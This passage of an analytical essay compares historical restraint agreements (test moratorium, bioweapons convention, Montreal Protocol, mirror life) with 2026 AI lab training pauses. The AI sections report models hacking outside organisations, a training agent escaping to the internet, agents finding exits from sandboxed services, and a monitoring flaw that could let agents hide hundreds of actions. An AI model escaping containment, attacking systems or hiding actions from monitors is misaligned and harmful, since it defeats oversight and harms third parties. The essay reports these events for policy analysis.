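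The three powers also never settled what counted as a test. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran 35 experiments that started brief nuclear chain reactions, each releasing less fission energy than a pound of explosive. American officials decided that these were not weapons tests, and the Soviets had no chance to object.

The moratorium ended openly. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September 1961. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever.

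The United States resumed underground tests after 14 days, but it needed nearly eight months to begin a full series in the atmosphere. Most of the Soviet Union's gain came from that delay. It could not have hidden the explosions, but it had hidden months of preparation. In Gan's model, too, a leader that needs time to restart can't sustain restraint for as long.

This is good evidence for the view that restraint is a repeated dilemma. Each side knew that the other would resume testing if it did, and that threat held both back for about 34 months, until Soviet leaders decided that testing was worth more to them than the pause. Starting the pause together had not changed what either side could gain by leaving it. President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

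### Two treaties that had a provision point

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol are a more direct test of a threshold, because both took effect only once enough countries had ratified them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons, needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It entered into force on 26 March 1975. By then the Soviet Union had secretly begun a large expansion of its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the programme continued until the Soviet Union collapsed. Estimates of its peak workforce run to about 60,000.

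The treaty had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials raised the matter the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little firm evidence of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

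A threshold of signatures therefore didn't produce restraint, even though the drafters had named the three countries that mattered most. It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained. It acquired weapons that its rivals lacked, but it never used them in a war, and it couldn't easily threaten others with weapons it denied having.

The convention is also an awkward case for people who rely on trigger strategies. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and did not restart its programme when it later suspected the Soviets. American officials thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. That meant the United States preferred waiting while a rival advanced (S) to a race (R), so it could not credibly threaten to resume. Its restraint lasted because it didn't depend on other countries' restraint, which is also why it did nothing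 to deter the Soviet Union.

To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986. Counting consumption as well as countries was sensible, because 11 small users could have changed little. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. Its trade restrictions and the availability of substitutes gave members reasons to stay in. By 2010, all members were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam.

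Some producers cheated. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, compared air samples taken at remote stations over many years. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast. They estimated annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

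Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to look for the source of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Too few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to locate the source of the rest.

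Those responsible for the breach made some money from it. Foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that CFC-11 was cheaper than the alternatives and worked better. After the reports, the Chinese authorities cracked down. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise.

The breach went undetected for six years, a long time, but it was still caught early enough. The ozone layer changes slowly, so the cheating probably delayed its recovery by a few years at most. No other country responded by making CFCs again, and none needed to, because the government of the country where the breach happened had reason to stop it.

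This case fits the view that a threshold is good for starting restraint but something else has to maintain it. It fits less well with the idea that parties could fund the inspection system through the same kind of threshold, because the stations that detected the breach belonged to scientific networks that existed to study the atmosphere. Those stations could detect it because the banned gas drifts across borders, whereas a banned training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

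### Restraint from something nobody can build yet

Biologists have recently begun to hold back from creating mirror life. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made from their mirror images. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural predators. They recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders not support such work, unless there is convincing evidence that it would be safe.

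Some of the scientists who called for restraint had been working towards creating mirror cells. Kate Adamala, the lead author, gave up her own research on them. The scientists set no minimum number of signatories and have no inspectors. They persuaded one another that creating mirror cells would be terrible for everybody, including whoever did it. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, they tried to put biologists in Safe Harmony, where each party abstains whatever the others do.

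The restraint on mirror life is encouraging, but nobody has really tested it. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so a laboratory that wanted to cheat couldn't have got far, and nobody has a product to sell yet. Some useful research is close to the work they want to prevent. Mirror-image drugs may last longer in the body, and researchers disagree about whether to stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. If that dispute grows as the work becomes profitable, mirror life will look more like frontier AI.

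### Before the pauses of 2026

Frontier AI was already profitable, or at least expected to be, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023. The institute called for a public, verifiable six-month pause that included all key actors. If companies didn't act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

No laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a model it would later present as better than GPT-4. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter. OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories wanted for a while because of its own schedule. Someone who judged restraint only by whether a company was training would have counted OpenAI as a participant.

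The letter is a poor test of a threshold pledge. It contained no conditional promise, so a company that complied would have had to stop first, without any commitment from the others. Its failure doesn't show whether companies feared stopping alone or didn't want to stop at all.

Anthropic once held back alone. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it delayed the first version of its model Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic fell behind in the chatbot market, which fits the usual objection, repeated in a text from Fudan University, that a laboratory that halts alone only falls behind. But the delay did not ruin the company, which raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic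 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). However, we would be less likely to hear from a company that waited and never recovered.

Anthropic later promised, in its first safety policy of September 2023, to pause training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

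The change is a small example of a contributor taking back its contribution. Anthropic openly withdrew the pledge after 29 months, and no other company could make Anthropic keep it. The new condition also reverses the logic of an assurance contract, because it releases Anthropic when rivals are close without requiring them to promise anything. By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies, rivals will usually be close.

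### Pauses after a company's own incident

Five months later, companies began to pause anyway. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the summer. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the pause to September, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on the delay in November.

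| Company and dates in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | OpenAI tightened its controls and resumed |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training got onto the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and cut the models off from the internet |
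| Anthropic, November to at least January | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | Still in force in early December |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

None of these pauses stopped everything. In July OpenAI halted work in which frontier models could run code or use tools connected to the internet, then checked each workload before letting it restart. During the two-week pause it strengthened its monitoring and tried to break into its own research systems. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the largest on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

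Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. OpenAI now expects staff to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, which is a continuing expense rather than a single payment.

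Anthropic reported similar trouble on 30 July, when it said its systems had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause began after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot. It lasted 11 days, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. When the company sent teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave its models limited internet access, according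 to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. (OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, but that was a decision about release.)

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. It had made no promise to its competitors, but the same delay would be a serious problem in an agreement between rivals. A competitor that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and that relied on public announcements, would have lost 22 days.

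Outside checking was also incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

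These pauses are weak evidence about restraint between rivals. OpenAI's models had attacked other people's computers, and OpenAI needed to prevent a repeat whatever Anthropic or Google did. A company that fixes such a problem gets much of the benefit itself, because it avoids lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps regulation. In the five-developer example, a developer that slows down alone gives up 4 and gains only 2 in safety. If a fresh incident gave that developer a further private benefit of 3 from slowing down, it would pause without any pledge and resume once the extra benefit had gone. OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern, although a company that simply cared more about safety after a fright might behave the same way.

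### Anthropic's delay, and waiting for rivals

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, though agreement looked difficult. After Amodei published his plan and the other leaders endorsed a slower pace, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they didn't, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, from the Associated Press, made the milder point that the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time.

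Anthropic's delay in November partly met the challenge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts it with OpenAI's pause in September, because Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted Anthropic's delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. The company had promised in 2023 to wait in similar circumstances but dropped that promise in February, so it chose to wait without being obliged to.

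The six-week delay equals a large part of a lead that is rarely more than a few months. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a METR study which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If so, a full stop of six weeks would give up almost as much progress as twelve weeks once brought. However, UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

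Anthropic did not make starting or continuing its measures conditional on what its rivals did. That is some support for Amodei's claim that companies can manage the first part of a slowdown by themselves, but weak support for anything longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

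OpenAI replied within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence, but did not announce its own delay. A few days is too short to call that a refusal. By early December, despite the employees' July letter and the researchers' pledge, no frontier company was known to have paused because a rival had, or to have signed a pledge that would take effect once a stated number of participants joined. So the most important claim made for threshold pledges, that companies would stop if they were sure the others would, has not been tested directly in AI.

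### How much such a small record can tell us

Two treaties had a provision point, and both were later breached. Even if they were a random sample of such treaties, two breaches out of two would be compatible with a true breach rate as low as 22 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. They are not a random sample, because governments tend to sign agreements they expect to find bearable, and historians prefer to study those that succeeded or failed spectacularly.

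The cases also differ in several ways at once. Under the Montreal Protocol, there were substitutes, trade penalties and a gas that scientists could measure from another country. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked most of these, and its breach lasted longer. With only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of substitutes and trade penalties. The AI pauses add few independent observations, because they involve two companies within half a year, and some of the same events alarmed both.

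Secret breaches distort the record further, because nobody can count the ones that go undetected. If 100 parties joined such agreements, 40 cheated, and the others eventually caught a quarter of the cheats, everyone would know of 10 breaches, but 30 of the 90 parties that appeared to have kept their word would also have cheated.

Detection also looks faster than it is if we judge only from known breaches. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach each year, discovery takes ten years on average. But ten years after a group of breaches began, only 65 per cent of them would be known, and those would have taken an average of 4.6 years to find. The six years for CFC-11 and the 14 for the Soviet programme also come from breaches that were found, so they are probably a poor guide to how long a well-hidden one can last.

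Chance has already affected what outsiders learn about AI companies. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research laboratory Transluce saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently say whose agents they were. A company has less reason to hide accidents like these than a deliberate breach of an agreement.

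Restraint can also go unnoticed. Few people would know that Anthropic had held back its first model if Amodei hadn't talked about it, and other companies may have dropped dangerous projects without telling anyone. Missing such cases is the opposite error, because it makes restraint look rarer than it is. There is no good way to tell which of the two errors is larger.
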